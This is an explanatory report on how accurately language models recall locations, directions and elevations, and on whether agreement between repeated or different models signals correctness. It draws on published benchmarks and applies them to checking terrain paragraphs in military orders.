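People who stand at a map say "here" and "along this ridge", but an audio recording doesn't capture where they are pointing. The tool then has to leave the location vague or fill one in, and a tool that writes in correct doctrinal format is likely to fill one in. Speakers can prevent most of this by saying the name or grid reference of each place as they touch it.

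| Error in the order | Example from the invented valley | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The officer warns that the west bank floods, and the order leaves this out | The transcript |
| Altered grid reference | Hill 310 moves from 421758 to 427158 | The transcript |
| Addition | The order hides the reserve in a wood that nobody mentioned | The transcript |
| Pointing | The officer says "we block here", and the order names the bridge | The transcript reveals the gap, and only the officer can fill it |
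| Mishearing | The officer says the bridge bears forty tons, and both transcript and order have fourteen | The recording, or the engineer annex |
| Misread map | The officer takes a spur for a valley and sends a company up it | A second officer at the map |
| Outdated map | Farmers have built a second bridge since the survey | Reconnaissance, or a local person |

Swapping the two middle digits of 421758, the grid reference in the second row, moves the hill 600 meters east and 60 kilometers south, because the fourth digit counts tens of kilometers. An officer who knows the area would see at once that this is wrong. Swapping the last two digits moves the hill 2.7 kilometers north, which could look plausible to anyone without the transcript or a map.

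Comparing the texts will not reveal the misread spur, because the tool faithfully recorded what the officer said and the two documents agree. Their agreement may even make the claim look better supported than it is, when both rest on one person's reading of some contour lines. The people standing at the map during the twenty minutes can catch the mistake, but they have to speak up while the plans officer is talking. An intelligence officer who has studied the same sheet may well do so. But everyone in the room is reading the same map, so only someone who has seen the ground can correct an error in the map itself.

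### The errors the section chiefs found

Lajeunesse and colleagues list the errors that section chiefs caught over the whole planning cycle: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (named lines on the map that units use to coordinate their movement), invented names for control measures, and time-distance figures off by 30 to 60 minutes. They give no counts and don't tie the errors to one tool, so readers can't tell whether the order drafted from speech had fewer. They also don't report anyone comparing that order with the transcript line by line.

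Three of the four kinds involve names and sequence. Searching the division's order or the transcript would expose them, provided the plans officer named the phase lines in the right sequence. The time-distance figures are calculated, and they depend on an assumption about terrain. A 12-kilometer march takes three hours at 4 kilometers an hour and four hours at 3, so an hour's error can come from a wrong distance, faulty arithmetic or an overly optimistic view of the terrain. Redoing the calculation would catch an arithmetic error. The speed depends on slope, mud and darkness, and checking it requires a map or someone who has walked the route.

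None of the listed errors is a false statement about the ground, such as a ridge that doesn't exist. The models may have made no such mistakes, the staff may have written all the terrain text itself, or the chiefs may have caught wrong unit names more easily than wrong ridges because they know their own units by heart. A list of caught errors isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The captains recommend that a brigade name a validator for each type of product before it adopts the tools. This is more specific than the staff college's general call for validation, though the captains don't mention terrain. A sensible validator for a terrain paragraph would be an officer who was at the map when the staff made the plan. The captains also warn that their tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that a real enemy would try to cut, and they advise staffs to rehearse without them.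 Losing the network would stop the tools from drafting, but an officer could still compare a printed order with a printed transcript.

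## GPSBench: how well models place towns, distances and directions (2026)

Colonel Bell told reporters that language models handle space badly but gave no measurements. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) provides some, from 57,800 questions with known answers. The questions cover towns, coordinates and routes but include almost nothing about height, so they can't show whether a model can interpret a ridge. They do separate two skills that a terrain paragraph combines. To write that a village lies 4 kilometers north-east of a bridge, a model has to recall where both places are and then work out the distance and direction. The best models worked out distances and directions almost perfectly when the question supplied the positions, but all of them were poor at recalling where small places are.

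### What the test asks

Truong and colleagues at the University of Melbourne took the places in GPSBench from GeoNames, a public database of place names, and used only towns with more than 15,000 people. They wrote 3,400 questions for each of 17 tasks and kept 1,020 per task for the final test. Nine tasks are pure arithmetic on latitudes and longitudes given in the question. The other eight need geographic knowledge, such as which town is at a given coordinate.

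GPSBench tested 14 models from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had no map, calculator or other tool. The team didn't tell them to reason step by step, though they could show their working, and it turned built-in reasoning down or off for most models that have it. These conditions are close to those of a staff officer typing questions into a chatbot without map software.

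| Task | What the model must do | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Calculate it from two coordinates | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Bearing | Calculate it from two coordinates | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Conversion | Turn a coordinate into another system | 39.3% | 90.8% |
| Area | Calculate it from the corner coordinates | 11.0% | 53.9% |
| Namesakes | Pick which of four towns with one name is at a coordinate | 99.5% | 100% |
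| Terrain type | Pick the type of ground at a coordinate | 62.8% | 72.6% |
| Direction | Give it for two named towns, without coordinates | 51.8% | 87.2% |
| Place naming | Name the town at a coordinate | 7.3% | 23.0% |

### Arithmetic on supplied coordinates

GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 percent on both distance and bearing. The correct distances come from the haversine formula, d = 2R arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)), where φ is latitude, λ is longitude, Δ is the difference between the two points, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. Finding the distance between two military grid references takes much simpler arithmetic, so a model that can apply the formula should be able to do that too.

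The test doesn't confirm this at the scale of a valley, however, because its towns are at least 50 kilometers apart in the distance questions and 100 kilometers apart in the bearing questions. Truong and colleagues describe scoring by average percentage error, but they also list tolerances. The tolerance for distance is 5 kilometers or 5 percent, whichever is larger. Hill 310 is 1.5 kilometers from the bridge, so an answer of three times the true distance would pass. Redoing the calculation by hand takes about a minute and is still worthwhile.

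Other calculations went much worse. Military grid references are based on the Universal Transverse Mercator system (UTM), which divides the globe into 60 strips and measures positions within each in meters. When GPT-4.1 converted the latitude and longitude of Ngong in Kenya to UTM, its answer was off by 25 kilometers in one direction and was missing a digit in the other. A staff that has positions in latitude and longitude should convert them with a GPS receiver or a conversion program before giving them to the model. Areas also need care, because GPT-4.1 named the correct formula for one polygon in Australia but gave an area 5.9 times too large.

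GPT-5.1 calculated bearings almost perfectly, yet it chose the right compass point from two given coordinates only 70.7 percent of the time, a low score that may come from the answer key. In one printed question, the model must choose north, south, east or west as the direction from a point in Kenya to a point in Portugal. The answer key gives west, but the paper's own bearing formula gives 321 degrees, which is closer to north. The key seems to be based on comparing the gap in longitude (42.7 degrees) with the gap in latitude (40.2 degrees), whereas the formula follows the shortest route over the globe. The two methods can disagree over thousands of kilometers, but they agree on a military grid a few kilometers across.

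### From country to town

Given a coordinate, the models named the correct country in 59 to 97 percent of cases, the correct province in 26 to 73 percent and the correct city in 1 to 23 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at all three levels. GPT-5.1's city score is uncertain because one table gives 2.5 percent for it and 12.9 percent for the smaller GPT-5-mini, and another reverses the two figures.

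GeoNames gives each town a single point, and a model that names the adjoining town gets no credit, but some of the wrong answers were far off. For the coordinates of Villanueva in northern Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a larger town in the same province. Truong and colleagues put Maicao 50 kilometers away, but the two towns' coordinates put it closer to 120. They also say that the answer Akure, for the Nigerian town of Emure-Ekiti, is in the right state, but Akure is the capital of Ondo State and Emure-Ekiti is in Ekiti State. Researchers who study geographic errors misjudged both answers, so a tired intelligence officer can make similar mistakes when checking a model's work.

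About 80 percent of the answers with the wrong city still had the right country, which makes the errors hard to notice. An officer reading about northern Colombia has no reason to question a mention of Maicao, since it is a real town in that region, whereas L'viv in a description of a desert would stand out.

Asking the model to recall a position doesn't solve the problem. Truong and colleagues gave the models a town's name and latitude and asked for the longitude, accepting anything within 0.1 degree, or about 11 kilometers at the equator. The average score was 8.3 percent and the best was 12.4. In *GeoBenchLLM*, Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues (2026) found much better recall in their largest model, which got 72 percent of the coordinates right on 87 questions about places in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Greece. These countries are well documented, so 72 percent is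 probably the ceiling for an open model of that size. Their smallest model got 1 percent, which matters to a unit that has lost its network and is running a small model on a laptop.

Truong and colleagues also shifted the coordinates at random by up to about a kilometer, and the scores hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the models understand coordinates in general and haven't memorized particular strings of digits. It is reasonable evidence against memorization, but a model that only knows which region a coordinate falls in would also give the same answer after a small shift. This insensitivity is a drawback for terrain analysis, because a kilometer is two-thirds of the distance from Hill 310 to the bridge.

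### Six kinds of ground

In the only task that deals directly with terrain, models identify the type of ground at a coordinate. According to the appendix, the classes are urban, coastal (within 5 kilometers of the sea), mountain (above 2,000 meters), desert, forest and agricultural. The team chose well-known places whose type it considered unambiguous, such as points in the Sahara and the Himalayas. The best model, GPT-5.1, still got only 72.6 percent right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 20.7 percent, not far above the 17 percent expected from guessing among six options.

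Part of this may again be due to the answer key. Central Brisbane, about 15 kilometers from the open water of the bay, is labeled "Coastal" in the main text and "Urban" in the appendix. The sample question also offers choices, such as river or lake, that are missing from the list of classes.

These classes are too coarse for an obstacle overlay. Hill 310 would not count as a mountain, and the class "forest" does not show whether tanks can pass between the trees. A correct answer in this task would not settle any of the five OAKOC headings. The result is mainly useful as a warning, since models that often get famous deserts and mountains wrong are unlikely to be right about the soil in a particular valley.

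### Famous names and larger regions

Some of the wrong answers come from place names given without a country or region, a pattern readers can learn to look for. When GPT-4.1 had to find the geographic outlier among five towns, it assumed that Rye was the one in England and chose Atkarsk in Russia, but the intended town was Rye in Australia. The models were almost always right when the question gave a coordinate and listed four namesakes with their countries or regions.

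GeoNames contains 847 names that occur at least four times, including 34 Springfields. A model's draft may therefore give a village the river, bridges and ring road of a city with the same name, even if the order gives the village's correct grid reference. Writing the district and country after each name in the prompt takes only a few words and should help. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, found a similar problem with text encoders, programs that turn text into numbers so that software can match similar passages. When encoders searched an entire list of 51,249 places, they often matched a name to a place very far away. Making them narrow the search by country and then province reduced the large errors but did little for the small ones.

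Models, like people, can also judge direction from the larger region a place belongs to. In 1978 the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to indicate the direction of Reno. Most pointed north-east, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is north-west of San Diego. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked three models 14 direction questions, ten times each. GPT-4 got 33 percent right on the seven questions where the larger region is misleading and 86 percent on the rest. It placed Reno correctly in two of ten attempts.

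The three models gave the wrong direction from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto in all 30 answers, so repeating the question would not have revealed the error. Toronto is further south than Portland, but the models usually put it to the north-east, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of both cities and still got the direction wrong.

However, the Toronto result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the bearing formula in GPSBench, the shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts at 78 degrees, slightly north of east. For Rome to Philadelphia, the expected answer was south-west, and all the models missed it, usually answering north-west. But north-west is a fair answer, because the shortest route leaves Rome at about 301 degrees. Reno is a better example, because it is north-west of San Diego by either method.

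Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the coordinates for 22 questions that match the set in *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper by the same Heidelberg team (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024). Accuracy rose from 70 to 100 percent on the ten questions about larger regions, and from 50 to 100 percent on the four that test whether a model treats Europe and North America as lying at the same latitude. That is five more correct answers in all, which fits the good arithmetic scores but is too few to give a reliable rate.

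Scores on two other biases stayed at 0 percent, with four questions for each. In one, a model treats towns in the same state as closer together than they are, and in the other it straightens a slanting coastline. Truong and colleagues suggest that these errors come from deeper limits in spatial reasoning, but a scoring fault seems at least as likely. Half of the eight questions are controls that shouldn't trigger any bias, and the older GPT-4 had answered three of those four controls correctly every time. Finding which of two cities is further west also takes only a comparison of two longitudes, and GPT-4.1 scored 99.1 percent on the much harder distance task.

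The general weakness also appears in a larger test. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) reports results for 28 models on compass-direction questions generated from templates. Newer models did better, but even those built to reason at length were not reliable on every question.

### Ground that few people have written about

Models learn about places from text, and people have written far more about some places than others. In GPSBench, the models named the town at a coordinate 14.7 percent of the time in North America, 11.0 in Western Europe, 5.9 in Southeast Asia, 3.8 in East Asia and 2.6 in South Asia. Scores on the distance task did not follow this pattern, ranging from 74.6 percent in Oceania to 83.3 percent in the Middle East.

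*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency in a different test. Models invented fewer facts about New York than about Beijing or London, and more about regions that appear less often in their training text.

Armies may have to operate in places that little has been written about. The staff college exercise that produced a grid reference in southern China was set in central Thailand, and even in a well-documented country, much less is written about a rural valley between two towns than about the towns. A model's accuracy on European capitals is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the area of operations.

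A staff can test this for its own area without a map. It picks ten villages whose grid references are in the order, leaves the order out of the prompt, and asks the model for the direction and distance between pairs of them. Comparing the answers with the order takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. If half the answers are wrong, the staff should treat everything else the model says about the area as a guess. Good results would be less informative, because a model may place the villages correctly and still have no information about the ford between them.

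### Newer models and smaller places

GPSBench tested models available by January 2026, and companies have since released several stronger generations. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newer ones on 70 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, covering places within an area of 5.8 by 4.9 kilometers, about as wide as a division's mobility corridor. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 got 12.0 percent right and GPT-6 Sol 11.5 percent, while two older models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS 120B, got nothing right. Models of the same kinds did far better when they could query a map database.

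These questions accept a coordinate only if it is within 50 meters and a route length only if it is within 1 percent, so the scores can't be compared directly with those in GPSBench. The compass questions are closer to what a terrain paragraph needs. When asked which of eight directions led from one place in the city to another, GPT-6 Luna was right 20 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Those figures are rough because there were only ten questions. Letting GPT-6 Luna reason for longer raised its overall score only from 3.1 to 4.3 percent, since more reasoning can't recover a location the model never learned.

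In a small trial covering four cities, Choudhary and colleagues also found larger errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. Accuracy also falls from large places to small ones when models work from images. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tests how well models identify locations from pictures, the five strongest models named the country in 81.5 to 88.9 percent of cases and the street in 27.3 to 45.5 percent.

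None of these tests covers hills, fords or bridge load limits. GPSBench uses towns and leaves out deserts, seas and polar regions in all but its terrain task, and LimoBench uses shops, churches and campus buildings. People write less about fords than about churches, so models probably recall fords less well, but these tests don't measure that.

Training a model on coordinates does not clearly solve the problem. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, on 34,680 of their questions. Its arithmetic improved by 4.3 points overall, and its score on naming towns rose from 0.8 to 1.7 percent, but its score on telling apart places that share a name fell from 99.7 to 82.6 percent.

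### Asking for grid references in an avenue of approach

A written avenue of approach is largely a chain of places with directions between them, and recalled geography does the most damage there. Suppose a draft for the invented valley reads, "From the bridge the avenue runs north-east to the mill village, then along the valley floor." North-east sounds right because the village belongs to a district that lies mostly north of the bridge. But in the order, the bridge is at 430746 and the village at 447731, so the village is 1.7 kilometers east and 1.5 kilometers south of the bridge, which is south-east. An officer can find this error by hand in under a minute by comparing the two grid references.

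The check works only if the draft gives a grid reference for every place it names and cites the line of the order each reference comes from. If line citations aren't required, the model may fill in missing references from memory, and the test with missing longitudes suggests how well that would work. If an officer searches the order and can't find the six digits, the reference probably came from the model's memory.

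Grid references also help to find omissions. The officer lists every place in the order whose reference falls between the start and end of the avenue, then looks for each one in the draft. The force may have to drive through a village that the draft leaves out. This method doesn't reveal places that the order also leaves out. It also can't show whether the valley floor between two villages is open, so someone still has to check that against the ground.

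## One Innsbruck landmark, asked for 100 times (2025)

A staff that doubts a sentence in a terrain draft and has no map can quickly ask the same model again or ask a different one, and may take matching answers as confirmation. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025), geoinformatics researchers at the University of Salzburg, ran a version of this check on a question with a known answer. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in the center of Innsbruck, Austria. They chose a column because it occupies a single point, unlike a town or a park, so its correct coordinates are clear.

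### Two clusters of answers

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, relative to the column | 214 m north, 39 m east | 316 m north, 2–3 m east |
| Scatter around the average, north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Scatter around the average, east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Typical error of one answer | 268 m | 317 m |

The scatter figures are standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the answers lie within one standard deviation of the average in each direction.

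The gap between the average answer and the column is the systematic error, and the scatter around the average is the random error. The typical error (the root mean square error) combines both. For GPT-4o it is the square root of 214² + 39² + 153² + 32², or 268 meters.

Averaging repeated answers reduces only the random part of the error, dividing it by the square root of the number of answers. Averaging five GPT-4o answers would cut the typical error from 268 to about 228 meters, and the average of all 100 would still be about 218 meters from the column. For Gemini, averaging 100 answers removes about one meter of a 317-meter error.

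If a lieutenant asked GPT-4o five times and marked the answers on a 1:50,000 sheet, the marks would typically stretch over about 7 millimeters from north to south, and the model's inconsistency would be obvious. Five answers from Gemini would fall within a millimeter of each other and look like one pencil dot. The lieutenant would probably copy the dot's grid reference into the order, even though the column is 6 millimeters to the south.

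The spread of GPT-4o's answers also gives a fair idea of how wrong they might be. An ellipse holding 95 percent of them is 15 millimeters long and 3 wide on the sheet, and the column lies inside it. The same ellipse for Gemini is less than 2 millimeters across, and the column is 17 standard deviations from its center. Even a staff asking only once would have done better with GPT-4o, although its answers were less consistent. If each model's answers follow a normal distribution, about one in six of GPT-4o's falls within 100 meters of the column, and almost none of Gemini's do.

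The prompt asked for six decimal places, and the sixth decimal place of a degree of latitude is about 11 centimeters. The number of digits in an answer therefore doesn't indicate how accurate it is.

Asking both models would not have helped much either. Their average answers are only about 110 meters apart, or 2 millimeters on the sheet, and both are well north of the column. An officer who took one answer from each might well conclude that the column was near the two marks.

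The test covered one landmark and two models that their makers have since replaced. The paper also doesn't report the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters each answer and so affects the amount of scatter. A staff whose software sets the temperature close to zero will see almost no scatter from any model.

### Why the answers lie to the north

The Golden Roof, the Court Church, the City Tower and other historic sights near the column are all north of it, and Abbasi and colleagues suggest that these sights pull the estimates north. The Golden Roof, the city's best-known sight, is about 350 meters north of the column, so Gemini's average answer falls within about 100 meters of the Golden Roof.

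The explanation is plausible, but one landmark can't confirm it. The models may instead have given a general position for the old town. Asking about several minor monuments whose famous neighbors lie in different directions could have separated the two explanations. In either case the answer moves toward a place that people write about more, much as GPT-4.1 named the larger town of Maicao for the coordinates of Villanueva.

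In the invented valley, a model asked to locate an unmarked ford might place it close to the bridge, because people mention the bridge. Surveyors remove a systematic error by measuring a known point and subtracting the difference from their other measurements. That correction would not carry over from the bridge to the ford if nearby landmarks cause the error, because its size and direction would then change from place to place.

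### Nine federal states

Abbasi and colleagues also laid a grid of 840 points, 10 kilometers apart, over Austria. They used it to test both heights and federal states. For the state test, they asked each model five times which of the country's nine states each point was in and compared its most frequent answer with Nominatim, an online service that turns coordinates into addresses. GPT-4o was right for 81 percent of the points and Gemini for 86 percent.

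GPT-4o recognized only 47 percent of the 73 points in the state of Salzburg. It recognized all 125 points in Tyrol, but it also placed about 44 points from other states there, many of them presumably from neighboring Salzburg. An officer in Salzburg who asked GPT-4o five times and took the majority answer would have been wrong more often than right.

The paper doesn't give the accuracy of single answers or count how often the five answers disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the vote helped. The number of disagreements would have been useful to staffs. If the split votes fell mostly on the wrong points, asking five times would be an easy way to find the doubtful ones.

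Checking against a second model would have helped here. GPT-4o missed 39 of the Salzburg points and Gemini missed about 9, so the two models gave different answers on at least 30 of the points GPT-4o got wrong. In Carinthia, though, Gemini was the weaker model, scoring 72 percent to GPT-4o's 86.

### Asking the same model again

Most research on whether agreement predicts correctness comes from outside geography. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers to each question. The questions were either graduate-level science with four options or contest mathematics with a whole-number answer. The rank correlation between how far the 50 answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

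GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent. In 77 percent of the science cases, at least 80 percent of its answers matched, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 28 percent of its high-agreement cases when prompted to reason step by step. In a smaller check with Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong in only 20 percent of its high-agreement cases. The reliability of a repeated answer therefore depends on the model, and a staff is unlikely to know the error rate for the one it uses.

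Ding found a stronger link between agreement and correctness in mathematics than in science for every model and prompt. The subjects differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the mathematics answers were whole numbers, which can be wrong in hundreds of ways, while each four-way science question had only three wrong options. A yes-or-no question is worse, because two wrong answers always match. "Does Hill 310 overlook the bridge?" is therefore a poor question to repeat. A model that is guessing has more room to contradict itself when asked "How high is the ground between Hill 310 and the bridge?"

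Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, and its majority answer kept the same content on only 35 percent of the questions. A staff that asks a model to choose among three valleys should list them in a different order each time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when asked again. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all mean the same as the first wrong one. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So as models improve, asking again may reveal a smaller share of their remaining errors.

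A detector that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The high scores show that variation is a good warning when it occurs. The low scores were nearly inevitable, since a method that looks for variation can't find errors that don't vary.

Repeated answers can also be averaged or put to a vote, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled five open models 25 times each on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events, and also tried pooling all 125 answers. None of the five ways they combined answers gave a consistent gain over a single answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9 percent of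 cases, so a staff can't correct a model's wrong belief by making its answers more random.

### Asking a different model

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, where random choice would give 33 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

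Later tests found the same tendency. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten sets of questions. It estimated how differently two models write by testing how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. After correction for chance, the most dissimilar pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance. Choosing a model that differs in more than its supplier seems to help, though few staffs could run this comparison.

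*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not show which one.

There is also good evidence for using a second model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, took 12 answers from one model to each of 30 contest mathematics problems. The most common answer was right 36.7 percent of the time, while the answer favored by a panel of four models from different companies was right 56.7 percent of the time. On graduate science questions the panel gained only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 percent of the self-consistent errors of a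 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were also self-consistent errors of a larger Llama model. That figure partly reflects the larger model's better knowledge, but it is far below the 87 percent in the legal test.

Liu gives a formula that helps to reconcile these results. It uses the accuracy of each model (a), the correlation between their errors (ρ), and the chance that a wrong model gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others (s). For two models, the probability that both give this same wrong answer is

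s² × (1 − a) × ((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The table applies it to two models asked for a ford's position. The inputs are invented, with ρ set at 0.5, and the calculation leaves out other coincidences.

| Each model is right | A wrong model picks the shared wrong place | Both right | Both give the same wrong place | Matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 10% of the time | 48% | 0.3% | 1 in 170 |
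| 60% | 60% | 48% | 10% | 1 in 6 |
| 20% | 10% | 12% | 0.7% | 1 in 18 |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 26% | 2 in 3 |

Agreement between two inaccurate models is good evidence only if they rarely make the same error. The lower accuracy is realistic for small places, since the best model Truong and colleagues tested named the right town for 23 percent of coordinates. None of these studies measured s for fords or hills. But GPT-4o and Gemini both put St. Anne's Column too far north, which suggests that two models can both give the location of a well-known neighbor instead.

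### Using disagreement

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that when a model confidently gave the same answer repeatedly, other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. Comparing two answers from each of five models identified errors better than comparing ten from one model. The method worked best when a question had a single correct answer, as questions about a bridge's position do.

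Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were to a second model. On a broad knowledge test, this measure scored 0.73 at separating wrong answers from right ones, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The method needs access to word probabilities, which a staff with only a chat window usually doesn't have.

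A staff can still use the simple version by asking two or three models for the same distance, width or position in separate sessions, so that no model sees another's answer, and comparing the results with the accuracy the plan needs. The models have to be different. The agents in the staff college trial all ran on one class of model, so asking a second agent would have been closer to asking the first one again.

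If the three answers put the ford 200, 900 and 1,500 meters downstream of the bridge, at least two are wrong, and the staff can strike the sentence about the ford from the draft without a map. If all three put it at 400 meters, the claim still comes from the model's memory, and the order should list the ford as an assumption until a patrol has checked the river.

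## 840 heights across Austria, and what such errors do to line of sight (2025)

Whether Hill 310 overlooks the bridge depends on the heights of the hill, the bridge and the ground between them. An officer without a map might ask a model for these heights and quickly work out the line of sight by hand, but the result is only as accurate as the heights. The Salzburg team that asked for the position of St. Anne's Column also tested how well models recall heights, and found errors of hundreds of meters.

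### A height every 10 kilometers

Abbasi and colleagues reused the 840-point grid from their test on federal states. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the latitude and longitude of each point and asked five times for its elevation above sea level. They then compared the median of the five answers, which a single outlier barely affects, with Austria's official elevation model.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
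|---|---|---|
| Average error | 114 m too low | 44 m too low |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 344 m | 394 m |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 362 m | 396 m |
| Furthest below the official height | 1,314 m | 1,765 m |
| Furthest above it | 1,240 m | 1,781 m |

Both models reproduced the broad relief of the country, and Gemini did better than GPT-4o in the east. Gemini's smaller average error can be misleading because its overestimates and underestimates were larger but canceled out. At a typical point, Gemini was slightly further off than GPT-4o.

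Abbasi and colleagues don't explain why the heights came out too low. One possibility is that people write more about towns than about slopes, and Alpine towns lie in valleys. If a model gave the height of the nearest well-known town, its estimates would be too low on most mountains. This would resemble the way both models put the column too close to Innsbruck's famous sights.

The spread is harder to interpret than the average. The official model has a height every 10 meters, and the team reduced it to one median height for each 10-kilometer cell but asked the models about a single point. A cell in the Alps can contain a valley floor at 600 meters and summits at 2,400. If the heights in such a cell ranged evenly between those values, a model that gave the exact height of every point would still show errors with a standard deviation of about 520 meters. The 344 meters therefore combines GPT-4o's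 own error with the relief inside the cells, and a reader can't separate the two using the published figures. The average is less affected, because points above and below the cell's median partly cancel out.

The paper's test statistics also fit about 964 values per model rather than 840. The extra values may come from cells along the border, which would not change the general picture. The mismatch is still another reason to treat the figures as approximate.

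### Older and newer models

Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023) seem to have published the first test of this kind, in *GPT4GEO*. They drew three straight lines through the Alps and northern Italy and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the height at ten points on each. They compared the answers with a European elevation model on a graph and concluded that GPT-4 had a good sense of the region's relief but was not very accurate. The points were roughly 35 kilometers apart, so the test could show whether GPT-4 put the Alps in the right place but not whether it could tell a valley from the ridge beside it.

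The answers also depended on the prompt. When Roberts and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the two ends of a line and asked for ten heights between them, it returned a series that climbed steadily from 200 to 1,800 meters. The line starts in the sea off Tuscany, crosses the Apennines and ends in the Adriatic, more than 30 kilometers from the nearest coast. Anyone who knows the rough shape of Italy can see that the last height is wrong, but in an unfamiliar valley the same series would look like an ordinary slope. The series also contains no ridge, so a sight-line check based on it would miss the Apennines.

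GPT-4 did far better on the heights of the world's 300 tallest mountains, with an average error of 0.07 percent, or about 5 meters on a 7,000-meter peak. Encyclopedias list those heights, but few texts give the height of an unnamed ridge between two villages.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Austrian test on newer models, though a general search could have missed it. The nearest substitute is a test of temperature, which falls with height. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked 17 model configurations for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land, without access to outside data, and compared the answers with ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. GPT-5's typical error was 1.9 °C below 500 meters and 11.7 °C between 2,500 and 3,000 meters, where its answers were on average 10.6 °C too warm.

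Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per 1,000 meters of height, so an answer that is 10.6 °C too warm would suit a place about 1,600 meters lower. The prompts named the nearest town where there was one, and GPT-5 may have given the town's temperature instead of that of the mountain above it. This fits the Austrian result but does not confirm it, because a model could give the correct height and still get the temperature wrong.

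Leaving out place names nevertheless raised the typical error by an average of 27 percent across 13 configurations. The Austrian prompt contained only coordinates, so an officer who adds the district and the nearest village might get somewhat better heights than Abbasi and colleagues did, but there is little reason to expect precise ones. The newest models that Choudhary and colleagues tested in Indiana located few places from memory, and a model that can't locate a landmark is unlikely to recall the height of the ground near it.

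### The sight line from similar triangles

Suppose an observation post stands at 520 meters above sea level and a road junction lies 4,000 meters away at 458 meters. A ridge at 473 meters crosses the line between them, 2,500 meters from the post. The ridge is higher than the junction and lower than the post, so the heights alone don't show whether it blocks the view.

The sight line drops 62 meters over the full 4,000 meters. The part of the line from the post to the ridge forms a smaller triangle of the same shape, so its drop is in the same proportion:

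62 × 2,500 / 4,000 = 38.75 meters.

The line therefore passes over the ridge at 520 − 38.75 = 481.25 meters, which is 8.25 meters above the ground. In general, if O is the height of the observer, T the height of the target, G the height of the ground between them, and t the fraction of the distance at which that ground lies (here 0.625), the clearance is

c = (1 − t) × O + t × T − G.

A positive result means the line is clear at that point, and a negative one means the ground blocks it.

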